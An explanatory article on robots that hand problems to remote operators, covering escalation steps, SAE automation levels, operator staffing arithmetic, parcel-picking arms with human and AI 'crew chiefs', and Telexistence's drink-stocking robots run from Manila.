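# Robots That Call a Remote Operator When They Cannot Solve a Problem

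## How a robot hands a problem to a remote operator

Many robots that work outside factories are good at one job, such as carrying, sorting, driving or flying. They run for minutes or hours without close supervision before they meet a situation their makers did not prepare them for. Even a person new to the job would often see a solution in seconds, but the robot cannot, because its software covers a narrow task and has no general ability to reason through an unfamiliar scene.

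A robot that cannot solve a problem can pass it to a *remote operator*, who may be in the next building or on another continent. The operator either answers a question or takes the controls. This handoff is called an *escalation*. The remote operator has nearly always been a person, though companies and laboratories have recently begun to try AI models in the role.

A robot that needs help for three minutes in every hour takes up, on average, a twentieth of an operator's time, which makes remote help commercially attractive. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), a design study of robots on city streets, argues that robots outside controlled settings will inevitably meet situations beyond their programming, and that this limit will be hard to remove in the foreseeable future. Forecasts about AI have held up poorly since then, but robots now in service do still call for help.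 The safety of the arrangement depends a good deal on whether the robot calls at all and what it does before anyone answers.

### The escalation cycle

A hypothetical robot cart carries clean linen from a hospital's laundry to its wards, using a map of the corridors, a laser scanner and a camera. When painters hang a plastic sheet across a corridor, the cart goes through six steps: it detects the problem, reaches a safe state, sends a request, receives an answer or gives up control, resumes its trip, and records the event.

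A robot must detect a problem before it can hand the problem to an operator. Here, the cart's scanner registers a solid surface where the map shows open floor. The software looks for another route and finds none, so a rule written by the cart's engineers triggers an escalation. How to write such rules well is a research subject. If the laser had passed through the plastic sheet, the cart would have driven into it without calling the operator. An error that the robot does not recognise, and therefore does not escalate, is a *silent failure*.

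Next the cart backs up two metres and parks against the wall so that a bed can get past. It does this before it sends anything, since the answer may take a while.

Then the robot sends the operator a photograph, the scanner's outline of the obstacle, its position on the map, and the question "Can I drive through?" Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, tested a robot that sent its operator the same question with a picture from its forward camera. One volunteer complained that the question needed more detail about what the robot proposed to drive through. The researchers concluded that the picture needed marking up, perhaps by highlighting the obstacle or drawing in the intended route.

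The operator, in a basement office, looks at the photograph and sees painters and a plastic sheet. The operator might reply, "soft obstacle, go through slowly". If the cart still won't move, the operator can steer it through with a joystick. The moment when control passes to the operator is called the *takeover*.

The remote operator's answer can be wrong. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such case. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

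The hospital cart pushes through the plastic very slowly, checks that its scanner readings match the map again, and returns to normal speed. Finally, it stores the images, the question, the reply and the times so that engineers can work on the weakness and investigators can reconstruct what happened. A requirement to record such data is on its way to becoming law for road vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, which require an on-board data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the draft regulation counts as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

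### Advising, driving and watching

"Remote operator" can mean any of three different jobs, and people arguing about driverless cars often misunderstand each other because they have different jobs in mind. The most careful definitions are in a voluntary car industry standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016.

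*Remote assistance* is information or advice sent to a robot that keeps control of its own movements. SAE International calls it "event-driven" because a distant human helps when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue the trip. In one example from its standard, a car comes to unannounced roadworks and a person sends it a new path around them, which the car drives by itself. In another, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The operator who sends "soft obstacle, go through slowly" to the linen cart is also providing remote assistance. The British standards body BSI (2023) adds that remote assistance excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. This is sensible because somebody who joins after the robot has stopped cannot prevent a collision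 two seconds away.

*Remote driving* is direct control of the robot's movements from a distance. The remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time, watches for hazards, and has the authority to overrule the vehicle's software. Many engineers call this teleoperation, a word that SAE International avoids because the literature uses it inconsistently. Connection delays affect remote driving more than they affect remote advice. If the joystick signal reaches the linen cart half a second late, the cart will have moved further down the corridor than the operator expects.

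The third job is *continuous monitoring*, in which somebody watches the robot the whole time, whether or not it has asked for anything. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive to an alert, giving the example that a person can hear a telephone ring without monitoring it. An operator who waits for requests can serve many robots, but won't learn of a failure that the robot doesn't report. An operator who watches the linen cart's camera all morning might see it heading for the plastic and stop it, but can watch only a few carts, so most of the saving in labour is lost.

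### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, with varying amounts of help. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. When a Level 3 system cannot continue, it alerts a person, who must be ready to take over promptly. A Level 4 system must instead bring the vehicle, without relying on anyone, to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Level 4 applies only within an *operational design domain*, the places, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system. Level 5 has no such limits.

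A car can ask for help many times a day and still be Level 4, as long as it never needs that help to stop safely. The remote assistant's job is to help the car resume its trip.

SAE International accepts that a vehicle may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, even in a live traffic lane. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2022, objected that this makes the term meaningless. If any stop a system can manage counts, he argued, then every system that can reliably brake to a halt qualifies, and Level 3 no longer exists as a category. He proposed replacing the term with two others. The *attainable* condition is the best the vehicle can do with its driving system in its current state. The *expected* condition is the best that a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road.

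Smith distinguishes stops that no driver could avoid from those that result from a failure of the driving system. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver, human or machine, could reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is all anyone can expect. If a deer knocks out the car's sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, but it stops in the lane because its software cannot detect whether the way is clear. That may well be the best it can do, but Smith still counts it as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is tricky to draw (a brake actuator, for example, is hard to place), but SAE International already draws that line elsewhere in the standard.

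The objection has some merit for robots that call for help, because they most often stop to wait for an answer. Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably Level 3, whatever its maker calls it, if it pauses in an active lane while it waits and a human driver would not.

Regulators have so far been permissive about where a vehicle may stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains draft guidance for the UN rules, which now use the term "mitigated" risk condition. Under this guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and examples of acceptable stopping places range from the nearest parking spot to the lane itself. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting rules, SAE pointed out that the text neither requires a manufacturer to report a vehicle that stopped successfully in an unsafe place nor defines an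 unsafe place.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest remote machines had little or no autonomy. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that around 1945 Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's movements inside a sealed "hot cell", so that people could handle radioactive material from outside. Electrical links and closed-circuit television later let the operator move much further away, but the added distance delayed the machine's responses. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that people control a machine badly when its responses reach them late, and the same problem soon arose with the Surveyor spacecraft on the Moon. Operators could cope by making a small move, waiting to see the result, and moving again, but this was slow.

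In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed *supervisory control* as a way to operate a robot despite communication delays. The human sends goals, constraints and plans, and a computer at the robot's end carries them out using its own sensors and reports its progress and difficulties. The scheme also helps when there is no delay but the robot must react faster than a distant person could, for example to avoid dropping something. Sheridan noted that one command station could supervise many such robots, which is the economic argument for nearly all the systems that followed.

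In supervisory control, the human directs the robot. Terrence Fong's thesis, *Collaborative Control*, replaced this arrangement with a dialogue in which the robot could ask the person for information. Fong and colleagues then watched eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. To make the robot ask questions, the researchers fed it false temperature readings and secretly stalled its motors.

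The volunteers learned to control the robot well, and several liked being asked questions, but some also tried to avoid them. Asked for a new temperature limit, one said, "I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." Another, who got a burst of questions while the robot was in a narrow passage, ignored it until it would not move. The robot repeated one question about battery power whenever the voltage fluctuated, and a volunteer compared it to spam. Some questions expired before anyone saw them. The study was small, with eight people taking part for an hour each, and they had to steer the robot as well as answer its questions, which most remote assistants today do not. Still, its conclusion that human help is a limited resource which a robot can use up has been hard to dismiss.

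*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) described CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that escorted visitors to meetings and asked whoever was nearby for help. CoBot's software estimated the chance of success for each action, and the robot asked a person when the estimate fell below a threshold. It had no arms, so its chance of opening a door was zero and it always asked. Its chance of driving down a corridor successfully depended on how certain its position estimate was. After the reply, CoBot updated its records and carried on. MIT Technology Review described one stopping at a lift and asking its companion to press 7. The robot's owner pays nothing for such help, but somebody has to be there. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore let the visitor assign a penalty to each question, which the robot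 weighed when it planned.

In 2009, the Readybot group had a prototype cleaning robot with most elements of a modern handoff. It could clear a table and load a dishwasher, and when it had trouble with something, such as a cabinet door, it sent a request to a remote operator over a broadband link. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots*, the operator could pick a prepared script, edit it, write a new one, or take complete control. Readybot intended one person to run a large team of robots this way, but at the time its software handled only one real robot and up to nine simulated ones.

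### How many robots an operator can serve

A short formula gives the load on a group of operators:

utilisation = N × r × s / m

Here N is the number of robots in service, r is the number of requests each robot sends per hour, s is the operator time each request takes, in hours, and m is the number of operators on duty. The robots send N × r requests each hour, which take N × r × s hours of operator time. Dividing that by m gives the share of the operators' time that the requests take up. The same ratio applies whenever several servers share one queue. *Identifying Critical Fleet Sizes Using a Novel Agent-Based Modelling Framework* (2020) uses it for taxis and their passengers.

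Suppose the hospital has 40 linen carts, each sending one request every two hours (r = 0.5), and each request takes three minutes (s = 0.05). With two operators, utilisation is 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.5, meaning the operators are busy half the time. With 76 carts, utilisation would be 0.95, still below 1, so a manager might reasonably wonder whether the same two people could handle that many.

Keeping two operators busy all the time would be a bad idea, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and operators cannot use a quiet period to handle requests that have not yet arrived. If requests arrive randomly and independently, and handling times vary as textbook queueing models assume, the average wait with two operators is s × u² / (1 − u²), where s is the average handling time and u is the utilisation. The average wait is one minute for 40 carts, about 13 minutes for 72 carts (a utilisation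 of 0.9), and about 28 minutes for 76. At a utilisation of 1 or above, the queue grows for as long as the load lasts.

Researchers have used models of this kind for vehicles. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) treats a team of remote supervisors as a single pool serving automated cars at many motorway on-ramps, and assumes independent arrivals at each. The independence assumption is questionable because one event can cause many requests at once. If a fire alarm shut every door in the hospital, all 40 carts would stop within a minute, and the average rate of requests would not predict how many came in the next half hour. To account for such *correlated requests*, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models the staffing of a driverless taxi fleet with requests that come in groups.

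Two of the other symbols are also hard to interpret. The time s includes working out what is going on, and it may grow when one person has more robots to look after. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) observed in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* that performance deteriorates when an operator must divide attention among several robots. The symbol r counts only the requests that robots send, so the formula does not distinguish a very capable robot from one that fails to notice its mistakes, since both can have a low r.

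### Four questions for any such robot

Handoff arrangements that look alike from outside can differ greatly in safety, and asking four questions reveals most of the difference.

1. Who notices the problem? It may be the robot, an operator who is watching, or a bystander who finds the linen cart tangled in plastic.
2. What may the operator do? Some can only pick an answer from a list, while others can draw a path or take the joystick.
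3. What does the robot do while it waits? The cart parked against the wall costs the hospital some late linen. The same cart stopped across the door of an operating theatre could cost a good deal more.
4. What happens if no answer comes? The wireless link may be down, or requests may outnumber the people available to take them. Smith raises a stranger possibility, in which the operator answers promptly and the vehicle's own software rejects every suggestion.

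## Parcel-picking arms helped by people and, in a trial, by an AI model

Sorting parcels is one of the simpler jobs that companies employ remote operators for. Parcels reach a robot arm in a heap, and the arm lifts them one at a time onto a conveyor that feeds a sorting machine. Plus One Robotics, a company in San Antonio, Texas, makes the vision software for such arms, and its customers include FedEx and DHL, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Its engineers always expected that the software would be unable to handle some parcels. At first, somebody had to walk to the arm each time this happened. Since about 2019, a second program, Yonder, has passed these problems to a remote operator, whom the company calls a *crew chief*.

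### How an arm gets help

A camera above the heap takes a colour image and measures depth. The company's vision program, PickOne, outlines each object and chooses one, and the arm lifts that parcel with suction cups. While the arm carries it away, the camera photographs the heap again, so the next choice is ready when the arm comes back. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* (2023) notes that the job would need no AI if all the parcels were alike.

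PickOne also estimates its confidence in its reading of the scene. When that estimate falls below a set threshold, the arm stops and the software contacts the crew chief over the cloud (Duddy, 2024, *Supervised autonomy*). The crew chief hears a beep, sees a still picture from the camera, and usually draws a four-cornered outline around the parcel to pick next. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, the picture shows an empty tote, so the crew chief clicks "Empty" and the arm moves on to the next tote.

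This is remote assistance as the car industry's standard defines it, because the crew chief only identifies the parcel and the software works out how to move the arm. Plus One Robotics' *Rethinking Robotics* acknowledges that the current tools limit how much detail a crew chief can provide.

A confidence threshold catches only the problems that lower the program's confidence. The arm sometimes lifts two parcels at once without registering any difficulty, and the second parcel can then go to the wrong destination. To catch these errors, the company put another camera over the spot where the arm sets parcels down, which checks the result of the pick regardless of the program's confidence. Erik Nieves, the chief executive, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that for carriers such as DHL, the system responds to a double pick by running the conveyor backwards to send the parcels into a reject bin. A worker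 on site deals with the two parcels while the arm carries on.

Parcel-picking arms can safely wait for an answer. At FedEx's hub in Memphis, Tennessee, the arms stand inside protective cages, according to Plus One Robotics' *FedEx Small Package Sorting Automation Expansion*, so a stopped arm doesn't get in anyone's way, and the parcels stay where they are. A short wait also has little effect on output. An arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour makes one every 3.6 seconds, so a ten-second stop means about three fewer picks. If nobody answers, the arm stands idle until a worker walks over, which can take 10 to 15 minutes without remote help, according to an estimate quoted in Supply Chain Dive.

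### What the company reports

Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives figures for 60 robots at five customers. Crew chiefs intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or 1.5%. They responded in 2 to 5 seconds, each intervention stopped the robot for 5 to 10 seconds, and remote help fixed more than 98% of the problems. The company reported these numbers itself, in an article defending its product against critics.

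At that rate, an arm needs help once in every 66 picks, or about every four minutes if it makes 1,000 picks an hour. If each request stopped the arm for ten seconds, it would still be working 96% of the time. If it had to wait ten minutes for someone to walk over, it would be working 28% of the time, too little to be useful in a warehouse.

The second of those percentages probably makes remote help look more useful than it is, because an arm with nobody to call could try its best guess. The company's savings claims also suggest this. It calculates that 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost $15 million ($50 each) if staff walked to the arms, and $750,000 ($2.50 each) if they helped remotely. Yet it puts the 2023 saving from the 3.8 million remote interventions at nearly $5 million, or about $1.30 each. If every one had saved $47.50, the total would have been about $180 million.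 The two claims would be consistent if only about one request in thirteen would otherwise have needed a walk. In that case, an arm without remote help would be working roughly 84% of the time, and the gain from remote help would be real but much smaller than the 95% cost reduction suggests.

The last 2% of problems still need a person on site. An arm that sends 15 requests an hour would need a visit about once every three hours, and a building with 28 such arms would need eight or nine visits an hour. The company accepts that sites will "almost always" need local staff.

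The company also does not expect the requests to stop. Crew chiefs' answers help to train later versions of the vision program, so the same kind of parcel should cause less trouble next time, but shippers keep changing their packaging. Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that a warehouse whose AI had learned every item in the building could run without people for "about two days" before something new arrived. The company lists oddities such as holiday designs on boxes, loose rubbish from broken packaging, and long strips of paper tangled with the parcels. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and retrieves individual goods, also calls for human help with the rare item it cannot handle.

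### How many arms one crew chief can serve

The company's figures allow a rough staffing calculation with the utilisation formula, N × r × s / m. An arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour and needs help with 1.52% of them sends about 15 requests an hour. Nieves said an intervention usually takes about six seconds, so each arm takes up about 91 seconds of a crew chief's hour, or 2.5%. One crew chief can therefore serve about 28 arms if they are to be busy no more than 70% of the time.

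The pick rate and the 70% are both assumptions. The rate, 1,000 picks an hour, comes from one clothing retailer that Vision Systems Design describes. It is consistent with the company's sample if the sample covers one year, since 250 million picks by 60 robots would then take each robot about 11 hours a day. Other sites run faster. Each of the four FedEx arms in Memphis sorted around 1,300 packages an hour in 2020, according to a newspaper article reposted by Plus One Robotics, and Nieves has said that parcel work requires at least 25 cycles a minute, or 1,500 an hour. In May 2026 the company livestreamed a system that averaged 2,488 picks an hour over about eight hours, according to Inbound Logistics (2026), which did not give the number of arms.

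| Picks per hour | Requests per hour | Share of one crew chief's time | Arms per crew chief at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (clothing retailer) | 15 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 1,300 (FedEx Memphis, 2020) | 20 | 3.3% | 21 |
| 1,500 (25 cycles a minute) | 23 | 3.8% | 18 |
| 2,488 (2026 livestream, if one arm) | 38 | 6.3% | 11 |

A faster arm takes more of the crew chief's time even if its software is just as good, because it makes more picks per hour and the intervention rate is per pick. The company's claim of "20 or more robots" per crew chief is well within this range. Port San Antonio (2020) published an older claim of "dozens", which would need slow arms or a lower intervention rate.

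One crew chief with 28 arms would also answer more slowly than the company advertises. Under textbook queueing assumptions, a request to a single operator who is busy 70% of the time waits about 14 seconds on average. If two equally busy crew chiefs share 56 arms, the average wait drops to about six seconds, because a request can go to whichever of them is free. Both figures are slightly too high, since a stopped arm sends no further requests. If the company does answer in 2 to 5 seconds, it must have a larger pool of crew chiefs or leave them idle more of the time.

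Nieves told Robotics & Automation News that remote help lets warehouses handle sudden surges "without adding headcount". That may be true for the warehouse, but crew chiefs still have to answer the extra requests. Suppose that Christmas packaging doubled the intervention rate at all 28 arms. Answering the requests would then take 1.4 crew chiefs, and with only one on duty, arms would sit idle while they waited for help. New packaging could easily cause many arms to need help at once, because a big retailer's new box reaches many buildings in the same week.

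Small fleets get little of the saving. Plus One Robotics offers crew chiefs around the clock, and staffing one position for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts. When the four FedEx arms started work in 2020, the company hired two more crew chiefs and FedEx hired a team lead on site, according to the San Antonio Report.

### An AI model in the crew chief's place

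The company has also tested whether an AI model could answer the requests. Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, by a staff engineer named Grollman, describes the trial. The company ran it partly because updates to a warehouse's vision program have to fit the customer's schedule, and its newer models sometimes can't run on seven-year-old computers. A larger model in the cloud could take over some of the crew chiefs' work without any change on site.

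Grollman divides the crew chief's work into three jobs: finding the outlines of the objects, choosing which one to pick next, and noticing when something has gone wrong. The trial covered the first two. The company worked with Google DeepMind and a firm called 66degrees to gather 6,000 scenes that PickOne had failed to handle, each with the outline that a crew chief had drawn to get the arm moving again.

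In the test system, SAM2, an image model from Meta, first outlined everything it could find in the picture. Software then discarded outlines that were too small (labels, for instance), too large, or outside the picking area. The system sent the remaining outlines to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and instructed it to select the best object to pick next. Gemini answered in the same format as a crew chief, so PickOne could have used its answer directly.

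The researchers first used held-back examples to check how often the AI system and the crew chief had chosen the same object. They counted a match when the area shared by the two outlines, divided by the total area they covered, passed a threshold. At every threshold, the choices matched in no more than 30% of cases. The mismatches came mainly from Gemini, which often picked a different outline even though SAM2 had usually outlined the crew chief's parcel.

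The AI system's choice can differ from a crew chief's without being bad, because a heap can offer several sensible picks. Crew chiefs generally take higher parcels before lower ones, and those near the outgoing conveyor before those further away. The trial report does not give how often two crew chiefs choose the same parcel, which would have been a natural benchmark. Expert crew chiefs reviewed the AI system's choices and judged 80% of them acceptable. Grollman compared this with the crew chiefs' own first-pass success rate of more than 95% and called it "a win for the humans".

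The people were probably better than the AI model, but the two percentages measure different things. The 80% is the share of the AI's choices that experts approved after looking at a picture, and those choices were never tried on an arm. The 95% is the share of crew chiefs' answers that worked the first time on a real arm. An approved choice can still fail if the suction cups don't seal, and a rejected one might have worked, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure how much worse the AI would have performed. To measure that, the company could have had arms carry out both sets of choices, or asked experts to rate both without knowing which was which.

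*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of Amazon arms that handles up to 6 million packages a day. The arms choose their picks with a model trained on whether earlier picks succeeded, which avoids the problem of treating one person's choice as the right answer.

The AI model scored 80% on scenes that one program had already failed to handle, but warehouses expect very few failures. Kacper Nowicki, the chief executive of Nomagic, another maker of picking robots, told Fortune (2026) that robots need 99.9% reliability to be allowed in the building. Rivière and Denain, who interviewed roboticists, put the reliability of comparable warehouse systems at over 99% and possibly 99.9%. Out of 1,000 picks, about 15 would go to the remote operator. If we generously assume that the trial's two percentages were comparable and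 that every pick an arm makes unaided succeeds, an AI operator that was wrong a fifth of the time would spoil three of those 15, for an overall reliability of 99.7%. A person who was wrong a twentieth of the time would spoil fewer than one on average, for an overall reliability just above 99.9%.

The AI system and the crew chiefs were closer in speed. A request to a crew chief takes about ten seconds on average, with four spent sending the image and six on the crew chief's work. The AI system averaged 3 to 7 seconds in different tests, and its slowest answer took 22 seconds. SAM2 consistently took about 1.5 seconds, and Gemini accounted for most of the rest. Grollman suspected that load on Google's servers caused the variation, and called the speed comparison a tie. Even with a 22-second wait, a caged arm picks only about six fewer parcels.

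The company decided that the accuracy gap and the erratic timing together ruled out letting the AI system direct arms by itself. It began exploring the system's use as a "pre-labeler", which would suggest an outline for the crew chief to accept or correct. This might make interventions much shorter, contrary to Nieves's 2024 statement that they were "not going to get much shorter". If a suggestion cut the crew chief's time from six seconds to three, one person could serve about 55 arms instead of 28. But if one suggestion in five is unacceptable, the crew chief has to check every picture carefully, which may take most of the six seconds.

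The company reached two billion picks in April 2026, after the trial. In announcing the milestone, Plus One Robotics (2026) again praised keeping people in the loop but reported no new result for the AI crew chief. AI models have improved since the trial. Google DeepMind (2026) released a version of Gemini for robots that is significantly better than its predecessor at pointing to objects and recognising whether a task has succeeded, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a newer version that follows a task's progress on video. A repeat of the trial today would quite likely beat 80%.

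Even with better choices of parcel, people would still have to do the crew chief's third job, noticing faults. The company left automating that job to future work. Spilled packages and torn conveyor belts are rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Hardware failures also often show up only after large-scale deployment, according to Christina Gomez-Terry, the company's head of operations (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

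Another obstacle is that the AI system answers with the outline of one object to pick, when sometimes the arm should pick nothing. If a box bursts, for example, the arm should leave the scattered contents alone because the sorting machine downstream cannot handle loose items. The company even removes such scenes from its training data so that the arms do not learn to pick up the pieces. A crew chief who sees the same arm drop parcel after parcel may also recognise a torn suction cup and call the warehouse's maintenance staff, as Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* describes. The arm had only requested help choosing a parcel, but the crew chief could spot the fault in the picture. If an AI system answered most of these requests, people would see fewer pictures, and somebody would have to find another way to spot the torn cup.

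## Shop and home robots that a worker takes over by headset

Telexistence, a robot maker in Tokyo, gives its remote operators virtual-reality headsets and hand controllers so that they can move the robot's arm themselves. A crew chief can solve most parcel problems by drawing an outline, but an outline is less useful when a can of coffee has fallen over at the back of a fridge. The operator has to choose an angle, close the gripper around the can and stand it up again, and moving the arm directly is the simplest way to give the robot those instructions. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, wants to bring the same method into private homes.

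### A dropped can in Tokyo

Telexistence's TX GHOST is a robot arm that works in the cold room behind a convenience store's drinks cabinet. Shop staff put deliveries on a stock shelf, and the arm moves the bottles and cans to the shelves that customers reach from the front. According to Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026), the arm runs 24 hours a day, places up to about 1,800 drinks a day, and restocks the best sellers first.

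Telexistence planned its first large rollout, to 300 FamilyMart shops, for August 2022, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the computing platform. The South China Morning Post reported that FamilyMart agreed to pay a monthly fee covering the robot's work, its maintenance and the support of remote operators. If that fee is fixed, Telexistence bears the whole cost each time an operator steps in, so it has a good reason to make this rare.

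The arm needs help when a drink falls over or, as *One Cool Robot* describes, when it meets an unfamiliar item or an obstruction. In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported on the takeover from the operator's side, and Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reprints the opening of that report. When a robot drops a can, a worker in a Manila office block puts on a headset and uses joysticks to recover it. The worker's employer, the Philippine company Astro Robotics, monitors the robots day and night.

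Taking over a robot by headset is the indoor equivalent of remote driving. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which retells the Rest of World report, puts a rescue at up to five minutes, compared with about six seconds for a crew chief's click. The delay does little harm, since a stalled arm in a back room is not in any customer's way and the shelf usually has other drinks on it. The distance also matters little, because a signal needs at least 0.03 seconds to travel the 3,000 kilometres to Manila and back, and a fallen drink can does not move in the meantime.

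The workers also do some monitoring. A Telexistence job advert lists duties that include checking that all the robots are running, watching the stock of drinks, ordering a robot to restock when a product runs short, and passing faults to a repair team. If an arm stops working without sending a request, a worker who watches stock levels can still notice, because the arm's shelf will empty.

The shop's own staff have to deal with some faults. *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) collects online comments on the machines, including a complaint from someone who had worked beside one. The commenter said that it "bugs out a lot", that each fault meant using an iPad or calling someone, and that people could trip over its floor rails. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but a count of headset takeovers could easily miss problems like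 these.

FamilyMart will offer the robot to every shop in Japan that wants one, starting in January 2027. The company told J-CAST ニュース (*ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で*, 2026) that the system cut the time spent restocking drinks by about 70% in trial shops. Several commenters objected that staff must still fill the shelf that the robot takes drinks from, and one called this "doing the same work twice". If the 70% figure is right, the objection is overstated, because filling that shelf evidently takes less time than the work the robot takes over. But restocking drinks is only one of many tasks in a shop, and nobody has published how many hours the 70% cut saves.

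### Can one worker look after 50 robots?

The Manila office had around 60 workers and served more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops when Rest of World reported on it. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* cites the same report for pay of $250 to $315 a month and for two figures that are hard to reconcile: the robots falter about 4% of the time, and each worker handles up to 50 robots at once.

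If 4% is a share of time, two of 50 robots need help at any given moment (50 × 0.04 = 2). A worker can wear only one headset, so a lone worker would fall further behind all day. One person could keep up with at most 25 robots, or about 17 if busy no more than 70% of the time.

The 4% may instead be a share of tasks, in which case the answer depends on how many drinks each robot places and how long a rescue takes.

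| What 4% means | Requests per hour from 50 robots | Time per rescue | Workers kept fully busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | – | – | 2 |
| Share of tasks, 1,800 drinks a day | 150 | 5 minutes | 12.5 |
| Share of tasks, 1,800 drinks a day | 150 | 24 seconds | 1 |
| Share of tasks, 180 drinks a day | 15 | 5 minutes | 1.25 |
| Share of tasks, 180 drinks a day | 15 | 1 minute | 0.25 |

One worker could serve 50 robots only if the shops are quiet and most rescues take much less than five minutes.

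Holistic News adds that an operator has to step in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift. One person can manage that, since even at five minutes each, the interventions would take 250 of the 480 minutes. But if they were spread across 50 robots, each robot would need help once a shift. At a 4% failure rate, it would then be placing only 25 drinks in eight hours, too few to justify installing it. The figures of 50 robots and 50 interventions probably don't describe the same worker on the same shift.

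The size of the workforce gives a better estimate. If the 60 work 40-hour weeks in shifts around the clock, roughly 14 are on duty at a time. With one robot in each of 300 shops, each worker on duty would look after about 21 robots. If each worker made 50 rescues a shift, every robot would need help about seven times a day. If that is 4% of its tasks, each robot would place about 175 drinks a day, which is believable for a small shop. Rest of World may instead have seen all 60 at their desks at once, which would mean five robots per worker and 750 drinks a day per robot. Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator* advert mentions only "over 100 stores", which would mean even fewer robots per worker, but the advert may be older.

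So "up to 50" seems to be a maximum, perhaps reached in the early hours of the morning, and the usual number is probably between five and 21. The 4% is most likely a share of tasks.

In 2022 Telexistence said that its robots could work without human help 98% of the time. Taken at face value, the later figure means that after three years in shops the robots needed help twice as often as the company had first said. However, the company made the 2022 claim as the rollout was beginning, when it had little experience of hundreds of different cold rooms, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The published figures do not show rescues becoming rarer, although the company argues for remote control on the grounds that the robots learn from each rescue and so need fewer over time. In 2026 Telexistence said only that the robot does "most" of the stocking by itself.

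### Physical work without migration

Telexistence's advert for the job, *VR Operator*, offers 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month. That is at the bottom of the range for Philippine call-centre workers, which Fortune gives as 15,000 to more than 120,000 pesos. The advert lists no requirement for headset experience, and the job is "strictly onsite", in an office in Makati, Manila's financial district.

Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, defends the arrangement by saying that Japan can't find enough people to stack shelves, and that those who are willing are expensive. Japan's working-age population is likely to shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, according to Fortune (2026). Japan has also been cautious about admitting more immigrants, so Villonco calls remote operation a workaround that lets companies move physical labour abroad. Before the company's robots were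 in shops, a Tokyo Metropolitan Government brochure imagined convenience stores that stay open all night because operators in other time zones run the robots.

The argument for this work is that it gives the Filipino workers a job. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents it as a way into robotics for people who would otherwise have to relocate to Japan. Some roboticists also hope to let people do service jobs from home. Logic's *The Body Shop* describes one of them, the Japanese inventor Yoshifuji, whose remotely operated café robots are meant for this purpose. Astro Robotics' workers benefit less because they still commute to an office.

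Critics object mainly to the pay. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, told Rest of World that technology firms were "in a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. The operator in Manila does part of a shelf stacker's job at Philippine rates, while a Filipino who moved to Tokyo to do that job would be entitled to the Japanese minimum wage and might eventually settle there. It is also unclear which country's rules should apply when a worker in one country controls a robot in another, a question that ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* raises about this case. The question will come up again, because Waymo also employs remote staff in the Philippines.

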